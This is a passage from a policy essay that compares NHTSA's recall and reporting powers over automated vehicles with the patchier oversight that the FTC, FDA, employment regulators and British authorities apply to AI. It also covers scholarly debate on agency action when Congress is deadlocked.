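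The dissenters had a reasonable legal point, since an honest customer might also want help writing a review. NHTSA, by contrast, can hold a manufacturer responsible for misuse it should have foreseen. But the reversal also shows how easily the FTC can undo its own orders. This one lasted about a year instead of the usual 20, and a different majority on the commission was able to undo it without a court, a new statute or new facts about the product.

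The FTC still pursues companies for false claims about what their AI products can do, a use of Section 5 that both parties support. The Rytr reversal mainly makes the agency less likely to act against a product because of how customers use it.

### Federal action against state AI laws

The FTC has also become part of an effort to displace state AI laws without an act of Congress. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with laws identified as burdensome could lose some federal broadband money. The order also gave the FTC until March 11, 2026 to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, according to Tech Policy Press.

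The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) came out in July, about four months late, and only as a proposal. The two sitting commissioners voted for it, and the public had until July 31 to comment. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have led users to expect answers as accurate as the technology allows, so a company deceives users if it secretly steers its system toward another goal, such as an ideological one. Ordinary mistakes, or "hallucinations," do not count as deception because the company did not intend them. On this reasoning, a state law that pushes a company into such steering requires what Section 5 forbids, and federal law prevails.

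The FTC's proposal mainly targets Colorado, whose 2024 AI law required companies to guard against discriminatory outcomes in decisions such as hiring and lending. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had repealed that version before the FTC published its proposal. The FTC argues that the replacement raises similar problems because a developer may still be liable for discrimination by its customers. It fears that developers will quietly adjust their models' answers to protect themselves.

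The preemption argument has several weak points. The technology policy group TechFreedom (2026) notes that Section 5 does not expressly override any state law, and that courts have long let states keep their own consumer protection rules unless those rules actually conflict with federal law. The International Center for Law & Economics knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also obey Section 5. The privacy association IAPP explains that a policy statement cannot create preemption that the statute does not already contain. A formal rule might carry more weight, but the FTC takes about seven years to write one.

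Perhaps the best counterargument is in the proposal itself, where the FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by telling users clearly what its system aims to do. A company could therefore adjust its hiring software to comply with Colorado's law, prominently inform its customers, and satisfy both governments. Arnold & Porter suggests the reply that state pressure leads to changes too complex to disclose fully and so obstructs the federal law's purpose. A judge might accept that argument against an extreme state law. But judges no longer have to defer to the agency's reading of its statute, and this reading stretches a general ban on deception a long way.

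Federal lawyers can challenge state laws more directly in court. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined a federal lawsuit over Colorado's law, according to PPC Land. A ruling against Colorado would bind the state, but the FTC's statement would not. In the meantime, even as a proposal, the statement may discourage companies from following state law, because the FTC has warned them that compliance is no defense.

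Preemption in car law at least comes from Congress, and it requires a federal standard to replace the state rule. If the FTC's theory succeeded, a general ban on deception would override Colorado's protections, and no federal rule on discriminatory software would replace them.

### The FDA and medical AI

Congress gave the FDA power over medical devices in 1976, and the agency treats software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The FDA must authorize most AI devices before they go on sale. The maker of a fairly ordinary device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A novel device of low or moderate risk goes through a separate review, and the riskiest devices need full approval, normally with evidence from clinical trials.

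The FDA's public list of authorized AI devices had passed 1,200 by mid-2025 and has kept growing. About three-quarters of the devices help doctors read scans and other medical images. The FDA authorized nearly all of them as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market, which allowed many to reach hospitals without a clinical trial.

Review before sale does not catch every fault. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 of 950 authorized AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43 percent of which came within a year of authorization. Some of these faults might have shown up in a proper trial. The pre-deployment approval that NHTSA's critics want for driverless cars would likewise depend on the quality of the evidence it required.

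The FDA has stronger powers than NHTSA once a device is in use. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, generally within 30 days, under a permanent regulation. Most recalls are voluntary, as with cars. But if the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause death or serious harm, it can order the company to stop distributing it immediately and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The company gets a hearing within ten days, after which the agency can order a recall. NHTSA must hold its public meeting before it can order a recall, and the cars stay on the road in the meantime.

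Software updates were a problem for both agencies because a program that changes every few months may soon be quite different from the one they examined. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve planned changes in advance. Suppose a company sells software that spots strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it every quarter with new images. It can submit a plan that describes the changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can release the updates it covers without applying again. Any other significant change needs a new application.

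Regulators of driving software have no equivalent of the change plan. Tesla altered its Autopilot remedy after releasing it, and Waymo's cars began passing school buses after a routine update. A change plan would have required the companies to state in advance what they would test, though it might not have prevented either problem.

All these powers depend on what the manufacturer intends the product to do, which leaves a large gap. GAO's *AI Chatbots and Mental Health* found that as of November 2026 the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Most general-purpose chatbots are not covered by device rules because their makers do not sell them as treatment, and a 2016 law excludes software that only promotes general wellness. As a result, a start-up that runs trials and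 claims to treat depression needs the FDA's permission, but a much larger company can have the same conversations with far more patients, without trials, if it makes no such claim.

### Employment and lending

Regulators of hiring and lending relied mostly on guidance, which did not last. In 2022 and 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published documents explaining how discrimination law applies to software that screens job applicants. It took them off its website in January 2025, within days of the change of president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents of various kinds in May 2025.

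The discrimination statutes themselves are still in force, and applicants can sue under them, as some have done over screening software sold by Workday. But the administration rejects the theory that a lender can be liable for a neutral practice with unequal effects. That theory matters for AI because a model can produce unequal results that nobody intended. According to Spencer Fane, the FTC's proposal on state laws draws on the administration's position. A bank that redesigned its software to follow the old advice now has to guess whether a future administration will bring it back. NHTSA's voluntary guidance on automated vehicles was just as easy to replace.

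### Britain's different choices for cars and AI

Unlike Congress, Britain's Parliament has passed a law on automated vehicles, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, the government must authorize a vehicle before it can legally drive itself. The safety principles guiding that decision must aim for authorized vehicles to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. A named company is responsible for how each vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is not liable for most driving offences while the system is on. The government can fine that company, demand information from it, and suspend or withdraw the authorization. Companies and managers that hide safety information can face criminal charges.

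This combines NHTSA's national reach with the kind of permit that California used against Cruise. It remains untested, and the government does not plan to have the whole system running until the second half of 2027, while robotaxis have been carrying passengers in American cities for years.

Parliament has not passed a comparable law on AI. In a 2023 policy paper, the government set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and ways to challenge decisions, and asked existing regulators to apply them under their own statutes. Those statutes leave gaps. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine companies up to a tenth of their worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act 2023. But in 2024 it said the Act covered chatbots only in certain cases, such as when users could share a chatbot's output with one another or when the chatbot searched the web. Ministers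 have since moved to bring more chatbots under the Act.

A country might rely on older laws for AI even without a deadlock like the one in Congress. A British government with a majority can usually pass its bills, yet it chose to legislate on self-driving cars and leave AI to existing regulators. Self-driving cars are easier to write a law about because they have one purpose, their driving can be compared with a human's, and cars were already subject to safety rules. A general-purpose model might draft an email, screen a job applicant and discuss a patient's medication, and three regulators could each have authority over part of that work.

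### A chatbot linked to repeated injuries

Suppose a popular American chatbot starts telling some users that they no longer need their prescription medicine. Over three months, 30 of them are hospitalized. The company sells the chatbot as a general assistant and makes no medical claims. What could officials do?

Nobody would automatically hear about the injuries. The White House task force's demand for incident reports may not cover them, and California's frontier AI law mainly concerns catastrophes, stolen models and loss of control. California's companion chatbot law does not require annual reports until July 2027, and those reports concern suicidal users. Doctors, families and journalists would have to notice the pattern themselves.

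The FTC could then demand records from the company through a Section 6(b) order or as part of an investigation. State attorneys general could investigate under their own consumer protection laws. The FDA could ask whether the company had promoted the chatbot for medical use after all, perhaps in an advertisement about managing a chronic illness. If someone had built the chatbot into a toy, the Consumer Product Safety Commission could also act, since it can seek recalls of household goods, though its authority over standalone software is doubtful.

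None of these agencies could simply order a general-purpose chatbot off the market. The FTC could ask a federal judge for an injunction, but it would have to show that the company had probably broken the law. The FTC could argue that the injuries were substantial and that users could not reasonably have avoided them, because they had no way of knowing the advice was wrong. The company would reply that tens of millions of people use the product safely. A judge who accepted the FTC's case would still be more likely to order better safeguards than a shutdown. The FDA could stop distribution within days if the chatbot counted as a medical device, but it probably would not count as one, because the company makes no medical claims.

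The Commerce Department could send another export-control letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, but such a letter would be poorly suited to protecting an American patient from bad medical advice.

State lawsuits are currently the closest thing to enforcement when a chatbot is accused of harming its users. On October 14, 2026, Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI. Iowa's complaint alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it had already built in protections for children and would keep improving them. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*).

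Such cases can lead a company to change its products. In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. But litigation on that scale takes years, and a settlement binds only the company that signs it.

The company in this example would most likely fix the chatbot on its own, perhaps in an afternoon, because the publicity would be terrible. But it would not have to declare a defect, show anyone that the fix worked, or notify the users who had received the bad advice, some of whom might still be off their medicine. By contrast, a carmaker whose driver assistance had been on in 30 crashes that put people in the hospital would have to report each crash to NHTSA and, if the cause was a safety defect, write to every owner.

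### NHTSA's powers and their nearest equivalents

The table covers general-purpose AI products, such as a chatbot sold without medical claims. It leaves out the FDA for that reason.

| NHTSA power | Nearest equivalent for general-purpose AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Order companies to report crashes | FTC orders under Section 6(b) | The FTC has not used them to require continuing reports of injuries |
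| Investigate a suspected defect | FTC and state attorney general investigations | Investigators must tie the harm to unfair or deceptive conduct |
| Require a recall | A court injunction or a negotiated FTC order | Companies have no duty to declare a fault, notify users and provide a remedy |
| Check whether a recall worked | FTC monitoring of companies already under an order | No federal check on fixes that a company makes on its own |
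| Seek civil penalties | FTC penalties for breaking an order or specific rule; penalties under state law | Usually no federal fine for a first violation of Section 5 |
| Write safety standards | FTC rules against specific unfair or deceptive practices | The process takes years, and the rules are not tests of how a model performs |
| Audit a company's self-certification | CAISI's voluntary tests | Companies do not have to certify anything and can decline testing |
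| Displace state law by issuing a standard | The FTC's proposed policy statement | The statement would not bind anyone, and no federal standard would replace the state law |

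## Is it legitimate for agencies to act when Congress has not?

When an agency's statute does not clearly cover a hazard, officials can leave the hazard alone or read the statute broadly. Courts decide whether a broad reading is lawful. Scholars disagree about whether officials should attempt one while elected legislators are deadlocked, and that disagreement has become part of the political debate over automated vehicles.

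### Old statutes and new problems

Freeman and Spence (2014), in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, defend agencies that act when Congress has not. They argue that as the two parties in Congress have moved apart, fewer changes to any law can attract enough votes from both, so statutes go longer without revision while technology and markets change. Agencies then have to fit old laws to problems the drafters never considered. The article's main examples are the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which used the Clean Air Act against greenhouse gases, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which applied a 1935 law to competitive power markets and wind farms.

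Freeman and Spence found that agencies are fairly cautious even when Congress lacks the votes to overrule them. Congressional committees can still hold hearings and threaten agency budgets, and the White House reviews the costs of major rules. Agency lawyers appear before the same judges year after year, which gives them a reason to avoid reckless claims. The energy commission, for example, encouraged states to join regional grid organizations but never required it. Both agencies they studied announced their plans early and took public comment.

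The article argues that it is legitimate for an agency to act under an old law because the Congress that passed the law chose the agency to administer it. Current members of Congress can change that choice by passing a new law, but until they do, they have no better claim than the agency to decide how the old one applies. A court that blocks the agency therefore extends the status quo, perhaps for decades, rather than giving voters the decision, and the public bears whatever harm follows.

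*Institutional Gridlock* (2020), an essay in The Regulatory Review, explains that the legal scholars Adler and Walker see a democratic deficit when an agency exploits an old law's ambiguity, because the agency relies on the votes of a past coalition for a policy that coalition may never have considered. The essay takes a more positive view, because reinterpretation can also bring policy closer to what people want now. The deficit grows as an agency moves further from a law's original purpose. NHTSA's software recalls stay close to what Congress wanted in 1966, while the FTC's proposal to override state AI laws stretches a ban on deceptive business practices much further.

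Others doubt the argument's premise that Congress is so helpless. Farhang (2021), in *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization*, objects to measuring Congress's output by the number of laws it passes rather than their content. Car safety gives this objection some support. In the 2021 highway law, Congress ordered NHTSA to write 11 rules, even though the automated-vehicle bills were stalled.

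Freeman and Spence chose agencies they knew well, and both agencies were working on problems the president cared about. The agencies' record in court since 2014 is mixed. In 2016 the Supreme Court upheld the energy commission's payments to customers who cut their power use, but in 2022 it rejected the EPA's approach to existing power plants. Judges have also stopped giving agencies the deference that Freeman and Spence's article recommended.

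The article's argument also relies heavily on open procedure, which some agency actions lack. NHTSA skipped public comment on its reporting order, and the Commerce Department did not publish its June letter to Anthropic. The argument for patient, visible adaptation of old laws therefore gives that letter little support.

### A model of gridlock and delegation

*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) uses a formal model to show why legislators who cannot agree on a policy might still agree to let an agency choose one. Lawmaking takes place over two periods, and three legislators matter: the median member, who proposes bills, and a "pivot" on each side whose vote any bill needs, much as most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Each legislator has an ideal outcome on a line and suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance from that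 ideal to the actual outcome.

The world changes between the two periods, so an unchanged law then produces an outcome that is higher or lower by a fixed amount, with equal probability. Everyone can see the change after it happens. An agency whose ideal outcome is known carries out the law and can adjust policy if the legislature has given it discretion.

Suppose the line measures how strict car regulation is in practice. One pivot wants 0, the other wants 2, and the current law produces 1.5. New technology will then shift the outcome by 0.5 in either direction.

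If the law stays fixed, the outcome is 1.5 in the first period and either 1 or 2 in the second. The pivot who wants 0 loses 1.5² = 2.25 in the first period and an average of (1² + 2²) ÷ 2 = 2.5 in the second, for a total of 4.75. The pivot who wants 2 loses 0.25 and then an average of 0.5, for a total of 0.75.

| What happens | Total loss, pivot who wants 0 | Total loss, pivot who wants 2 |
|---|---|---|
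| The law stays fixed | 4.75 | 0.75 |
| An agency keeps the outcome at 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| An agency keeps the outcome at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| An agency aims for 1.5, then for 1 or 2 after an election | 4.75 | 0.75 |

Both pivots prefer an agency that keeps the outcome at 1.5, because a steady result is better for them than a gamble with the same average. The pivot who wants 2 would reject an agency that aims for 1, because that pivot would lose too much. With these numbers, Callander and Krehbiel calculate that the legislature will delegate if the agency's ideal lies between about 1.39 and 1.54.

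The pivots could not get the same benefit by promising to correct the law later. If the outcome drifted up to 2, the pivot who wants 2 would block the correction. Delegation solves this problem because the agency can update the law while Congress is gridlocked, and taking away the agency's discretion would require the same votes as passing a new law.

This suggests that broad old statutes can serve legislators of both parties, but the argument depends on assumptions that fit NHTSA imperfectly. The model's agency has stable aims and can adjust policy at once, and no court can stop it. NHTSA can take years to write a rule, and its aims change with the president. The table's last row adds an election to the original example. If a new president shifts the agency's aim by 0.5 in either direction, the legislators are no better off than if they had left the law alone.

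The agency must also choose from policies that the statute permits, so the model does not support an agency inventing a new power. In the model, delegation does not usually work perfectly, because when Congress can limit the agency's discretion, whoever controls the agenda can use those limits to gain at other legislators' expense. In a later paper, *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, Callander and Martin (2025) add competition between parties. They argue that an outdated law gives the majority a chance to demand more and the minority a chance to obstruct for electoral advantage, so a law may not be updated even when everyone agrees that it should be.

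### What a failed bill tells an agency

The failure of the automated-vehicle bills does not clearly show what Congress wanted. Opponents of regulation can say that legislators considered national rules and chose not to adopt them, while supporters can say that legislators knew what NHTSA was doing and let it continue.

A bill's failure is not reliable evidence that Congress either approved or opposed agency action. A bill can fail because a group with enough votes to block it prefers existing law to that particular package. The 2017 self-driving car bills stalled mainly over state powers, and senators never voted on whether NHTSA could recall driving software. The agency already had that power under existing law, and the bills' failure did not change it.

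Courts have sometimes inferred limits on an agency's authority from other laws Congress passed. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA could not regulate tobacco, although nicotine seemed to fit the statute's definition of a drug. The justices relied partly on several tobacco laws that Congress had passed without giving the FDA that authority. In 2007 they found no comparable series of laws to stop the EPA from regulating greenhouse gases. Enacted laws are much better evidence of what Congress intended than a bill that never got a vote, though the Court also gave weight to Congress's repeated refusals to act when it ruled against the EPA in 2022.

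What a failed bill implies about an agency's authority depends on what the bill would have done. If it would have granted the power an agency now claims, its failure should at least make officials hesitate. If it would have limited state law or allowed more exemptions, as the car bills would have, its failure reveals little about powers the agency already had. Officials also should not treat Congress's silence as permission. Congress has never prohibited NHTSA from licensing robotaxis, but the agency would still need a law authorizing it to do so.

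Some people want courts to read old statutes narrowly so that Congress has to act. The tobacco ruling seems to support them, since Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco nine years later. Freeman and Spence consider this an exception, and say the FDA's own investigation made the new law possible by exposing how companies manipulated nicotine levels. Nine years is a long time to wait for a safety rule, and the automated-vehicle bills have taken about as long without producing one.

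### Soft law and agency threats

An agency can also avoid stretching its statute by not issuing binding rules. Hagemann, Huddleston and Thierer argue in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* that informal methods are gradually replacing traditional regulation of many new technologies. These methods, known as soft law, include guidance, working groups and voluntary standards. They create expectations that nobody can directly enforce, according to the definition Hagemann adopts in the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About Soft Law*.

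NHTSA's early policies on automated vehicles are a common example. The Mercatus Center's *Safety Exemptions and the Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Vehicles* praised them for letting companies pursue different designs quickly. One objection is that companies can ignore them. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* favors soft law for AI because legislation is so slow, but reports that about two-thirds of the programs it reviewed had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were met. The more effective programs had credible indirect enforcement and were seen as legitimate.

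In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defends agencies' use of threats, a more forceful tool than ordinary guidance. A threat is a warning letter, speech or private meeting in which officials describe the behavior they want and signal that they may act if they don't get it. Wu thinks threats are most useful when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, because a formal rule could lock in a mistake for years, while doing nothing would leave the public without a say at a critical time.

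Wu's best-known example is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms." The commission soon investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. The company paid $15,000 to settle without admitting wrongdoing. The process was quick and cheap, and many customers presumably benefited.

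Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, argues that Wu offers a false choice. An agency that lacks facts can investigate, hold workshops or ask for public comment, and it can use expedited rulemaking in an emergency. Courts later ruled more than once that the Federal Communications Commission lacked authority to impose this kind of internet rule, so Madison River had apparently settled over a duty that did not exist. A small company may also fail before it can find out whether the agency was right. Brito describes a toy company that went out of business after threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

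Brito's objection is strong where officials want something they could not lawfully order, but weaker where they threaten to use a power the agency has. When NHTSA tells a carmaker in a meeting that it sees a defect, the company knows the agency can open a formal proceeding and that a judge will review the result. The White House task force's October demand for incident reports from AI companies had no such backing, because it cited no law.

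Even a lawful threat from an agency can escape scrutiny, because companies rarely test whether the agency would carry it out. Publishing the agency's request and the company's answer would help, and NHTSA already publishes many of its requests.

### Owens on the powers NHTSA already has

Owens, a former acting head of NHTSA who now works at Nuro, thinks the 1966 Act gives the agency enough authority to create a national framework based on common traffic scenarios. NHTSA would publish the scenarios first, then tests for them, and finally binding standards, with public comment at each stage. Owens compares the basic tests to a human driving test, which doesn't cover every strange event either. A manufacturer would certify its vehicle for particular conditions, such as highways in dry weather, and the vehicle would have to meet the standards for those conditions. NHTSA would still handle rare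 failures through recalls, and companies would share data about unusual situations.

The plan also addresses the worry that companies would program their cars to pass a fixed course. NHTSA's regulations already let it test a vehicle at any value within a stated range. A standard could therefore cover several intersection layouts and pedestrian positions, and the agency could choose among them without telling the company. Because the range would be public, a company that failed would find it harder to call the test unfair, though a judge would still have to accept that the test was objective.

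Owens wants this partly to keep investment in the United States. Most other countries require government approval before a new vehicle goes on sale, which has slowed development there. But in 2022 Germany and the European Union issued standards for approving automated vehicles. Owens expects companies to prefer places with clear rules as they move from testing to mass production.

The plan would have good legal authority and plenty of public participation, but its main weakness is that it would take about ten years. Owens replies that manufacturers adapt while a standard is still being developed, and notes that most new cars already complied when NHTSA finished its rules on stability control and rearview displays. Mashaw and Harfst, however, take the stability control figures as a sign that the agency waited for manufacturers to adopt the technology first. If they are right, a slow standard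 mostly confirms what the industry has already decided and would put the least pressure on the companies that need it most.

### Frazier and Thierer on the cost of delay

In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer regard the failure of the 2017 bills as a deadly mistake. They point to more than 278,000 deaths on American roads from 2018 to 2024. They accept that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths, but argue that they would have brought automated vehicles to more places sooner and saved many lives. They dismiss the safety groups' objections as "rubbish" because states would have kept most of their control over road safety.

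They are right that delay can kill people, and that these deaths get less attention than a robotaxi crash. But the total number of deaths on American roads, about 40,000 a year, is a poor guide to how many the bills would have prevented. Suppose the larger exemptions had put 100,000 perfectly safe robotaxis on the road, each driving 50,000 miles a year. Human drivers would cause roughly 60 deaths over the same 5 billion miles. Those 60 lives a year would be well worth saving, and several such fleets would have saved more, but still only a small share of the total.

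Companies also probably could not have built such a fleet in 2018. That March, an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The best evidence that driverless cars are safer comes from Waymo's more recent record. Federal law already allowed companies to deploy automated vehicles with ordinary controls, so the main obstacle may have been the technology rather than the missing statute.

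Frazier and Thierer apply the same lesson to AI. They count more than 1,500 pending AI proposals across the country and want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models. States could still promote AI literacy and run regulatory "sandboxes," in which companies try new products under relaxed rules. The argument for a single national rule is stronger for a model sold everywhere than for a taxi that operates in Phoenix, because one state's law on the model can affect customers in every other state.

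But car companies freed from state rules would still face NHTSA's recalls, while the developer of a general-purpose model faces no equivalent. Congress could reduce the risk by displacing state rules only once a federal replacement is in force. Whatever the policy's merits, Frazier and Thierer at least ask Congress to make the decision. Unlike FTC commissioners, legislators who voted to override state AI laws would have to defend that vote to their constituents.

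### Brooks and Cummings on stronger safeguards

In testimony to a House subcommittee, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety called for mandatory standards, independent review and better data (Brooks, 2026). He opposed the January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act because it would limit states without setting federal safety rules.

In the testimony, Brooks also defends some of what NHTSA has done without Congress, but asks for a firmer legal basis. Brooks called the reporting order a powerful tool but warned that an administration could revoke it at any time. The AV Safety Data Act, which Brooks supports, would write the order into law and extend it to incidents other than crashes. Brooks also wants stricter rules for driver assistance, which the SELF DRIVE Act left out even though driver assistance has been involved in far more deaths than higher levels of automation. Because many more cars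 have driver assistance, the death counts do not show which technology is more dangerous per mile, but they do show where most people are currently exposed to the risk.

Another objection is to a draft of the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act that would make an exemption take effect automatically if NHTSA did not decide on it within a year. A deadline would help companies that have waited too long for an answer. But after losing so many staff, the agency might often miss the deadline, and vehicles that do not meet federal standards could reach the road without any official having judged them safe.

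The best reply to Brooks is that rejecting an imperfect bill has drawbacks too. The February version kept more state powers than the January draft and would have required the mileage data that researchers lack. If safety groups hold out for complete federal standards, they may go another decade without either the standards or the data. Brooks could answer that the gridlock that blocks new laws would also make a bad preemption clause hard to repeal.

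Missy Cummings, an engineer who joined NHTSA as a senior safety adviser in late 2021, worries more about whether officials understand the technology. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings argues that automation shifts human error from drivers to programmers. Programming errors can stay hidden until the car meets an unusual situation. Cummings opposes a ban or a pause, but wants agencies to set operating limits for AI and issue permits instead of letting companies regulate themselves.

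Waymo's later safety record weakens some of that article's doubts that automated cars would outperform human drivers, but the school-bus and construction-zone failures support the article's warning about unusual situations. A permit system would still need a legal basis, which California has and NHTSA does not. Cummings also suggests better pay, university placements for officials, and scholarships in return for government service. An agency could begin some of this without a new safety law, and doing so would help it use whatever powers it has more effectively.

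### Yacoub on review before sale

In *Liability and Regulatory Oversight of Semi-Autonomous and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Amin Yacoub proposes the largest change, which is for Congress to let NHTSA review new vehicle technology before companies can sell it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles*, Yacoub compares this with the FDA's review of medicines, which can still move quickly in an emergency. Early review might also help manufacturers, who lose money and customers when they recall a product.

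When NHTSA raised the idea of requiring approval in advance in 2016, the Mercatus Center argued that this would prevent the trial and error that leads to better products. The R Street Institute's *Self-driving car makers shouldn’t have to ask NHTSA ‘mother, may I?’* warned that approval could take years, as it does in aviation. It also quoted NHTSA's statement that serious violations of safety standards are rare, but those standards do not test automated driving, so the statement is weak evidence about it.

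The concern about delay is more serious, because driving software changes much more often than medicines. If every update needed approval, a fix for a dangerous fault could wait in the same queue as a new feature. NHTSA could avoid this by approving plans for updates in advance, as the FDA does for some medical software, and by letting urgent repairs go first. NHTSA would need many more engineers to do either.

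*Regulation of Emerging Risks (2016)* takes a middle position and directly challenges Wu. It argues that agencies need a lot of evidence before they can regulate, and that by the time they have it, the new industry is powerful enough to resist them. It proposes letting agencies impose a moratorium on a risky technology while they organize experiments to learn about the danger. For robotaxis, this might mean allowing small fleets in a few cities and expanding them only as results come in. Both this proposal and Yacoub's plan would need new legislation, so neither helps an agency decide what to do while Congress is stuck.

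### Whom the public trusts

National surveys find that Americans want more regulation of AI but do not have much faith in the government to provide it. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on a survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024. In that survey, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. But 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

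Trust also differs by party. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that 44 percent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54 percent trusted it, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Pew surveyed 3,605 American adults in March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, so some of that gap probably reflects opinions of the president rather than of any regulator.

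The most relevant result on driverless cars comes from Pew's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), which found that nearly nine in ten people surveyed in November 2021 wanted driverless vehicles tested to a higher standard than ordinary ones. Most of them had probably never seen a robotaxi, and opinions may have changed since. The question also left out the tradeoff between stricter testing and getting a safer technology sooner.

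These results give some political support to Brooks, Cummings and Yacoub, but they do not determine what NHTSA may lawfully do. Even if nine in ten people wanted the agency to license robotaxis, it would need Congress to give it that power. The questions about "the government" also do not distinguish between Congress, the White House and a particular agency. Someone who distrusts all three might still want an NHTSA engineer to check whether a robotaxi will stop for a school bus.
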